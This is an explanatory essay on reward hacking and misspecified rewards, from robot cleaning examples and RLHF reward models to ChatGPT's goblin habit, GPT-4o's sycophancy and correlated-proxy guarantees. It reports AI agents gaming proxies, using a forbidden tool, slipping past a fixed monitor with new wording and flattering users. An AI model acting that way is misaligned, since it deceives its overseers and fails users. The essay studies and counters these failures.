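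Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs as a short list of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", because nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of computer states. The true return can then be recovered if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs across all observations. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent these beliefs, but have not tested the idea.

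Another approach is to let the evaluator see more of what the agent does. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained small language models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden tool that revealed the answers. The reward depended only on the final answer. An eight-billion-parameter model used the forbidden tool in 0.1 per cent of cases before this training and in nearly all cases afterwards. Li and colleagues then added a monitor, a second model that reads the full record of the agent's actions and quotes evidence of any cheating. A fixed third model checks the accusation and, if it holds up, rewards the monitor and penalises the agent.

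Training this monitor alongside the agent cut forbidden tool use to zero, and the agent answered 47 per cent of questions correctly without the tool, up from 33 per cent before any training. A fixed monitor that only gave verdicts left forbidden use at 37 per cent, and at almost 100 per cent with two smaller agents. In some runs with the fixed monitor, cheating fell at first and then rose again as the agent came across wording that the monitor missed.

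Li and colleagues prove that, in their idealised game, the agent and the monitor both end up honest if the penalty outweighs any gain from cheating and the checker's errors are small enough. If a correct accusation scores c and a false one −c, the checker's average score must always be off by less than c/2. The checker's accuracy mattered in practice. When they removed a simple test of whether the monitor's quotations appear in the record, the checker accepted about half of all false accusations, and the agent kept using the forbidden tool almost every time. The method also needs a complete record, because it cannot catch effects in the world that no log contains.

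### What the remedies assume

The most obvious remedy is a second camera. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, for instance by taking the lowest. In the office with four messes, a robot that covers one of two cameras still gets −4 for that step. It can then cover the other at the second step and earn 0 from then on, for a total of −4, which is better than the −6 for cleaning. With a third camera, covering them all earns −8, so cleaning is the better policy. But with six messes and a shift of at least six steps, covering three cameras earns −12 and cleaning earns −15, so the designers would need a fourth. Adding cameras doesn't help if the robot can reach the light switch, because it can blind all of them in one step.

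Extra sensors therefore help only as far as they fail independently and are harder to defeat than the task is to do. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a related method called decoupled reinforcement learning, in which the agent can learn about the reward of a state without being in it, for example from a person's account of what happens under the bucket. With several sources, the agent can detect and discard corrupted ones if enough of them remain sound. Capping the reward doesn't help here, as Amodei and colleagues note, because a robot that closes its eyes collects an ordinary reward rather than an extreme one.

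Designers can also measure the result later. Suppose a manager inspects the office after randomly chosen shifts and replaces the camera's total with the true one. Cleaning earns −6 either way. Covering the camera earns −20 if the manager comes and 0 otherwise, so cleaning is better when the chance of an inspection exceeds 30 per cent. A heavier penalty would allow rarer inspections. The calculation assumes that the manager can find what the robot has hidden and that the robot cannot predict the visit. The second assumption did not hold in the short-cut experiment, and the agents behaved accordingly.

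Some harm appears only after the agent's work is over. *RLHS* (2025) argues that Lang and colleagues count only what a user gains during an interaction, and instead bases feedback on how the user's later decisions turn out. This identifies advice that sounded good but led to a bad purchase. The method assumes that the consequences arrive while someone is still measuring, and that the measurement can separate the agent's contribution from other causes.

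The third option is to compute the reward from a predicted state of the world, as in the lower half of the camera table. Bill Hibbard proposed such utility functions in 2012 as an answer to the delusion box, because an agent that cares about the office in its model gains nothing from a false picture. The approach needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of gross errors, but a model can be good enough for moving around an office and still be wrong about how a smear on the lens changes the picture. An agent that maximises the predicted reward has reason to seek out those errors.

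Even a perfect model does not prevent reward tampering, since a robot that can edit its reward program could make it return 0 regardless of the expected number of messes. Amodei and colleagues suggest using the original program to score plans before the agent acts, so that any plan that includes editing the program can receive a low score. This requires an agent that plans ahead and foresees that its actions would change the program. An agent that learns by trial and error may make the change first and be rewarded for it. They also suggest isolating the agent from the reward program, and monitoring a deliberate weakness so that designers can stop an agent that exploits it. A sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and exploit a weakness that nobody is watching.

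## How can a reward refer to an abstract quality?

Isolating a reward program protects the rule inside it, but for some goals nobody knows how to write that rule. A program could score an office for tidiness by counting the objects on the floor, but it would then penalize a waste-paper bin and miss a desk buried in old cups. Special rules for bins and cups would still not cover chairs, plants or a parcel waiting to be posted. "Helpful" and "playful" are even harder to define, because whether an answer is helpful depends on the question and on who asked it. Yet most people can tell which of two offices is tidier.

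A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's judgements to output a reward, so the designer supplies examples instead of a formula.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

The method in use today goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Others had trained agents from human ratings and rankings before, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for goals that people can recognise but cannot necessarily demonstrate. Their system runs three processes at once:

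1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls the two equal or declares them impossible to compare.
3. The reward model adjusts to fit all the choices collected so far.

Fitting the model requires a link between rewards and choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards over clips A and B, the method assumes that

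P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It is called the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings use the same idea. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the choices people made. If the model gave clip A an 88 per cent chance and the person chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the person chose B, the loss is 2.13, so the network changes most when it gave a low probability to the clip the person chose.

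Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 10 to both clips' totals leaves the difference unchanged, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since a person can press the wrong button even when one clip is plainly better. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

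Their first tests used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained with human feedback beat one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

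The backflip experiment had no existing reward function to hide from the agent. Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated hopping robot to flip backwards and land upright, and it learned to do this repeatedly from 900 comparisons given in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height and included two smaller terms. The robot trained on this formula also flipped, but far less elegantly.

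The researchers judged the elegance themselves, and they had also made the comparisons. Still, the experiment shows an advantage of a reward model, since the researchers could consider elegance when making comparisons even though their formula had no term for it. The disadvantage is that nobody can tell what a neural network rewards by reading its weights, whereas anyone can read the formula and see that it rewards fast rotation.

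The reward model also needs new comparisons as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents learned bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops. The reward model then has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged, and its estimates may be too high.

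### Two features that always occur together

A reward with two features shows why those estimates can go wrong. Suppose a company wants a playful chatbot. Let p be 1 if an answer is playful and 0 otherwise, let c be 1 if it mentions a goblin or another creature and 0 otherwise, and let the reward be

r = w₁p + w₂c.

The predicted choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference in reward,

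w₁(p_A − p_B) + w₂(c_A − c_B).

Now suppose that every playful answer in the comparisons mentions a creature and no other answer does. Then p and c are always equal, and the difference becomes (w₁ + w₂)(p_A − p_B). If people choose the playful answer 88 per cent of the time, the data fix the sum of the weights at 2 but do not determine how it is divided between w₁ and w₂.

| Weights | Neither | Both | Playful, no creature | Creature, not playful |
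|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three rewards fit the data equally well, since the data contain only the cases in the "Neither" and "Both" columns. More comparisons of the same kind would not separate them. Training methods often penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours the reward that splits the weight evenly, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². A creature word on its own is then worth half as much as both features together. The chatbot can raise its reward on a dull answer about tax by mentioning a goblin, which is probably easier to learn than being funny.

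*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. It is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. The missing zero point is harmless in runs of fixed length, because adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change how policies rank. The ambiguity between playfulness and creatures is harmless only if the chatbot can never produce one without the other.

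The designer could add comparisons in which the two features don't vary together. If 10 pairs in 1,000 are like this, they determine both weights in principle, but the estimate then depends on ten human choices, some of them mistaken. The designer would also have to suspect in advance that creature words could be a problem.

Real networks make this kind of mistake. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used the known rewards of three simulated tasks to generate more than 52,000 comparisons. They gave the reward models all the information needed to work out the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

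| Task | Accuracy of reward model on unseen comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the example runs approached from the front, so the spoon's distance from the mouth and its signed position rose and fell together. The network learned the signed position, which is 10 when the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 centimetres behind. Since lower values were better, the robot tried to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

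The learned rewards ranked these bad policies above the good ones, which rules out a failure of the training algorithm. High accuracy on unseen comparisons did not reveal the problem, because those comparisons came from the same kinds of runs and contained the same correlations. The reaching robot's policy got worse as the network received more irrelevant features.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Chatbot developers apply the same method to written answers. People or AI models choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to score higher on the reward model while staying close to a reference policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this as compressing many human aims into a single number, which can come to depend mostly on surface traits such as length or an authoritative tone. Training too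 hard against a reward model, known as overoptimisation, makes the problem worse.

ChatGPT picked up a stranger trait, a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces it to the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the word in a few replies. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which did not look alarming at the time. Such mentions became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had selected a personality called Nerdy.

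The instructions for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality described a "playful and wise AI mentor" who promotes science and critical thinking and uses playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Instructions to be playful might have produced some mentions of goblins even if the reward was not at fault. To check the training itself, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers containing those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to creature metaphors.

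Answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, which could weaken the comparison. A stricter test would score the same answer twice, once with the goblin and once with a neutral word in its place. But the later spread of the habit is hard to explain as playfulness the designers wanted.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. As creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions. According to OpenAI, the habit spread to other answers and then reinforced itself. Some highly rewarded answers contained creature words, so the model wrote more of them. Some of the model's answers then became examples for a later round of supervised training, which made the words more likely again. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the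 examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

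The two-feature reward illustrates how a score for playfulness could come to include goblins, but it is not something OpenAI found. OpenAI's account does not explain how the Nerdy signal produced its scores or claim that playfulness and creature words always occurred together in its data.

The case also points to a problem that better comparisons would not solve. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and a person comparing two answers might reasonably prefer the one with the goblin every time. The fault is how often goblins appear across thousands of answers, which a reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot measure. The designers of the cleaning robot had the same problem with their limit on average breakages.

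### Combining several signals

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because of the way the update's reward signals combined. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the old version three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

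OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

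Adding a useful signal to a reward can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a signal based on users' clicks scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With nine-tenths of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.54. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The order reverses when the clicks carry more than three-sevenths of the weight. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this, because only the weights change.

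OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was unlikely to expose a fault in the same kind of feedback. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a launch over poor behaviour, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good.

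OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not publish the weights or separate tests of each change. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that user approval can differ from helpfulness than that the new signal alone caused the fault.

### Judging a goal from its description

Each new quality requires new comparisons. A vision-language model reduces this work because it has already learned from large amounts of text and images what words such as "drawer" and "open" refer to. The designer describes the goal in a sentence, and the model scores a video of the robot against that description.

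In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on real robots. They asked 22 models to score videos from 1 (no progress towards the described task) to 5 (perfect completion). Even the best model, RoboReward 8B, was off by an average of 0.67 points. They had trained it for this purpose, and it narrowly beat the much more general GPT-5 mini.

Lee and colleagues' training method addresses features that occur together. Most robot videos show successes, so a model could do well by ignoring the instruction and giving every video a 5. Lee and colleagues therefore kept each video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns a 5 for that task, but a low score for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short to show partial progress. Without these extra examples, the average error of a smaller version of the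 model rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

They then trained a robot arm on two tasks that the model had not seen, using three sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 80 and 90 per cent is only two trials, and the gap between 5 and 10 per cent is only one. The robot trained with RoboReward 8B beat the one trained with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by eight trials on the first task and seven on the second, and RoboReward 8B had the smaller error on the videos. Replacing the person still lowered the success rate, especially with the toy monkey.

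A reward that depends on a sentence can change when the sentence is reworded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept 2,390 robot videos fixed and tested about nine paraphrases of the instruction for each. One model gave the same video a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result, general-purpose models gave both failing and passing scores to between 16 and 61 per cent of the videos, depending on the model. The two RoboReward models did so for 9 and 11 per cent.

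These figures count a video if any of its paraphrases produce conflicting verdicts, which makes the models look less stable than they would with a single rewording. A single paraphrase reversed the general-purpose models' original verdicts 5 to 26 per cent of the time. Larger models were not reliably more stable. The largest Qwen model gave contradictory verdicts more often than a version about a seventh of its size. Models that gave contradictory verdicts more often also picked worse runs from a set of candidates, even when their average errors were similar.

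Designers can run the same check on their own reward models before training by rewording the goal and seeing whether the score changes. The check requires no formula or true reward, but it cannot show that a stable score is correct. To test correctness, Lee and colleagues had people verify the labels on every test video. This is quick for a drawer, and a cheap sensor could replace both the people and the model. No such sensor exists for tidiness or playfulness, so a designer who doubts the reward model has to go back to the people whose judgements trained it.

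## When does a correlated reward stop tracking the task?

People can test a reward model only on behaviour that someone has already seen and judged, and much simpler measures have the same limit. In the bleach example from Amodei and colleagues' survey, a cleaning robot earns reward for using bleach because more cleaning ordinarily takes more bleach. Suppose the robot has been working under a reference policy that the office finds acceptable, and its logs contain four kinds of job.

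| What the robot does | Share of jobs | Litres of bleach (proxy reward) | Rooms cleaned (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light clean | 33.3% | 1 | 1 |
| Normal clean | 33.3% | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy clean | 33.3% | 5 | 5 |
| Pours bleach down the drain | 0.1% | 20 | 0 |

Across these jobs, litres of bleach used and rooms cleaned have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Yet the policy that uses the most bleach pours 20 litres down the drain on every job and cleans nothing. Pouring bleach away hardly lowers the correlation because the robot does it on only one of every thousand jobs. It still maximizes the reward when done every time, because it gives four times as much reward as a heavy clean and a trained robot can choose it on every job.

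### More pressure, less cleaning

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in Britain. In the bleach example, the measure gradually stops tracking the task. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each kind of job by e^(β × litres) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly training optimizes the proxy. At β = 0, the robot follows the reference policy.

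| Pressure β | Litres per job | Rooms per job | Share of jobs that use the drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 2.3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 78% |

A little pressure helps, because the robot does fewer light cleans and more heavy ones. Beyond a β of about 0.2, the extra bleach goes down the drain. As β rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the number of rooms the robot cleans falls from 3.3 to 0.9, although its reward and options stay the same. Designers who tested only the first three settings would have seen bleach use and cleaning rise together. Similarly, the early rise in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did not look alarming.

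In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on faulty proxy rewards in four environments. They varied each agent's capability by changing the size of its neural network, how finely it could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents typically earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. Such a drop makes an agent hard to monitor, since tests on a slightly weaker version may not reveal the problem.

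Pan and colleagues also sorted faulty rewards into three types. A misweighted reward combines the right aims in the wrong proportions, as when saving bleach counts for more than cleaning. A reward with an ontological error measures the wrong quantity, as in this example, where it measures litres instead of rooms. A reward with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time, as when it covers the cleanliness of only one corridor.

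### Proxies that no agent can hack

The safest proxy would be one that an agent could optimise without limit. In 2022 Joar Skalse and others studied such "unhackable" proxies, for which a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) summarises the 2022 finding that a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

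A small change to the example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the drain is locked and 5 litres of bleach now clean only 4 rooms, while 1 and 3 litres still clean 1 and 3. If the robot must always use the same amount, its three policies rank in the same order by litres as by rooms. But if it can vary the amount, it could use 1 litre on 45 per cent of jobs and 5 litres on the rest, averaging 3.2 litres and 2.65 rooms. This policy ranks above always using 3 litres when the reward is litres used, but below it when the reward is rooms cleaned.

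The robot's average return changes linearly as it shifts probability from one option to another. If the relation between litres and rooms is not a straight line, the two rewards will therefore rank some pair of mixed policies in opposite orders. The only proxies that avoid this are rescaled and shifted copies of the true reward, and constant rewards, which rank all policies equally. If the robot is restricted to a short list of policies, the proxy only has to rank those correctly. But designers can seldom rely on this restriction, because a neural network usually outputs probabilities and passes through many mixed policies during training.

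### Measuring from a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues set a weaker requirement for a proxy. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

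The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. Training an agent on that would also lower the true reward, but nobody would call the result hacking. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never reaches. In a traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. Higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but the trained cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

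The threshold allows a fair amount of behavior that the office would object to. A robot that poured bleach down the drain on three jobs in ten and did heavy cleans on the rest would average 3.5 rooms. This would not count as reward hacking, because the reference policy averages 3.0.

From their definition, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a minimum for the true reward of a new policy. Let z be the true reward and z̃ the proxy, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is

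e = z̃ − r · z.

Under the reference policy, e has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy changes the share of time the agent spends in each combination of situation and action, which Laidlaw and colleagues call its occupancy measure, from μ₀ to μ. The average of e becomes

Σ (μ − μ₀) e = Σ [√μ₀ · e] · [(μ − μ₀) / √μ₀].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this cannot exceed the square root of the sum of the first factors squared, times the square root of the sum of the second factors squared. The first of these sums is the variance, 1 − r². The second is the chi-squared divergence,

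χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀,

which becomes very large when a policy often does something that the reference policy rarely did. Since the new average of e is also the gain in proxy reward minus r times the gain in true reward, it follows that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Applied to the bleach robot, with all gains in standard deviations, the formula gives these results:

| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
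|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy clean on every job | 1.15 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| Drain on every job | 9.88 | 999 | −1.85 | −1.83 |

The formula thus distinguishes the two policies without anyone counting rooms under either. The proxy gain from the drain is more than eight times the other policy's gain, but the penalty for making a rare action routine outweighs it.

A positive guarantee concerns the average result, so a policy can have one and still do more of what the designers wanted to avoid. In this example, the policy with the highest guaranteed gain does heavy cleans on about 95 per cent of jobs and uses the drain on the other 5 per cent. Its guarantee is 0.90, higher than for heavy cleans alone. It cleans more rooms than the reference policy, 4.7 on average, but pours bleach down the drain about 50 times as often.

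Despite the factor 1/r, a weaker correlation lowers the limit on the guaranteed gain. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this gain cannot exceed √χ² multiplied by (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. The multiplier is 0.68 for a correlation of 0.93 and 0.27 for a correlation of 0.5. They also construct, for every r between 0 and 1, a case in which no policy has a positive guarantee even though some policy improves on the reference under both rewards. Following the formula in such a case would prevent reward hacking, but it would also prevent any progress.

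Designers have to know r before they can use the formula, and rare events make r hard to estimate. About nine in ten logs of 100 jobs would not include the drain. Designers with such a log would see a perfect correlation, and the penalty is zero when r = 1. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the reference policy's behavior. Designers who had never seen the drain in the logs could only treat it as outside the guarantee, and would have to notice that the trained robot had found it.

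### Staying close in practice

Developers usually keep a chatbot near its reference policy by subtracting from the reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy makes each choice than the reference policy does. The policies in the pressure table result from such a penalty, since each one maximises the expected litres multiplied by β, minus the KL divergence.

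The KL penalty grows slowly when a rare action becomes common. It increases about sixfold, from 1.1 for a heavy clean on every job to 6.9 for the drain on every job. The square root of χ², which Laidlaw and colleagues use instead, increases about 22-fold, from 1.4 to 31.6.

They also change the penalty to compare occupancy measures. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, and small differences there can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this drift. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ when a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools.

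Computing the occupancy penalty directly is impractical, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish situations the new policy encounters from those the reference policy encounters. They use its output to estimate how much more likely each situation is under the new policy, and they reduce the reward accordingly. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO) and test it on five tasks. The table gives the true reward, with traffic and glucose in thousands; higher is better.

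| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

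Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every task. Training with the new penalty always did better than both the reference policy and training with the usual penalty, though the difference between the penalties was small for the chatbot. Staying close to a mediocre reference policy limited improvement in the pandemic task, where the penalised policy barely improved on the reference while an agent trained on the true reward did far better.

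The chatbot test used a large reward model as the true reward, instead of human judges, and a smaller one as the proxy. This setup follows work on reward-model overoptimisation that Gao and others published in 2022, and it lets researchers measure both rewards as often as they like. But the large model was also a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that training could hack it too with enough pressure, so they left out the last column for the chatbot.

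All the penalised results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who lack the true reward could not choose the strength this way, so the results show what the penalty can achieve when its strength is well chosen.

### Training against every reward that fits

ORPO optimises one proxy and relies on the penalty to limit reward hacking. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, since any of them could be the true reward. Their Max-Min method trains the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest return.

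Searching through all those rewards would be impossible, but Liu and colleagues found a formula for the worst one. In standard deviations, it gives

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the bleach robot, the guaranteed gain from heavy cleans rises from 0.68 to 0.77. The figure for the drain becomes −1.83, the actual loss. Because the formula describes the worst reward in the set, no guarantee based on the same three quantities can be higher.

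Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same five tasks. The worst-case columns show the lowest average gain across all rewards in the set, in standard deviations. For the tomato task, these columns leave out situations that the reference policy never reached.

| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
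| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-Min has the better worst case in every task, by a very large margin in two of them. ORPO still did better in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks when judged by the true reward the researchers had in mind. That comparison favours ORPO because Liu and colleagues used the true reward to set its penalty. They set Max-Min's r using its worst-case result, which designers could calculate for themselves.

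ORPO did poorly in the worst case partly because its second network received too little training to recognise unfamiliar situations. In traffic, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04 per cent of its time in situations that the reference policy never reached. Further training of the second network halved that figure, and Max-Min reduced it to zero.

However, every worst case in the table is negative, so neither method guaranteed an improvement in any task. An exact copy of the reference policy would have scored zero on this measure, so Max-Min training did not find the best policy even by the method's own standard. This is probably because the method has to estimate how unusual each situation is.

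The choice of r also matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min with nine values of r in each of the four tasks other than the chatbot. Of the 36 policies, 23 earned less true reward than the reference policy. In all four tasks, the value they selected was among the successful ones, which is encouraging, but the margin for error is small. They suggest estimating r from a sample of behaviour for which people supply the true reward, but a small sample can miss the behaviour that matters, as in the case of the bleach logs.

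A variation of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This assumption excludes many implausible rewards, and it produced a positive guarantee in both tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. The guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the possible rewards could also use features that appeared in the true reward but not in the proxy. In the pandemic task, the feature missing from the proxy was the political cost of restrictions.

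### When the reward leaves something out

Missing features can do harm even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose that under the reference policy the robot works for 4, 8 or 12 hours, each equally often, and always spends half its time cleaning and half putting things back in their places. The office values a shift at

√(hours of cleaning) + √(hours of putting things back),

where the square roots mean that each extra hour of either adds less. The proxy counts only the first term. Since the two terms are always equal in the logs, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of exactly 1.

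A robot trained on the proxy spends all 12 hours cleaning. Its proxy reward rises from an average of 1.95 to 3.46, and its true reward falls from 3.91 to 3.46. The guarantee doesn't apply, because the robot never neglected either task under the reference policy. The harm depends on the two activities competing for the same hours and on each extra hour of an activity being worth less than the last. If every hour of either activity were worth the same, 12 hours of cleaning would be as good as any other full shift. If the robot could put things back without losing cleaning time, it would gain nothing by leaving them out.

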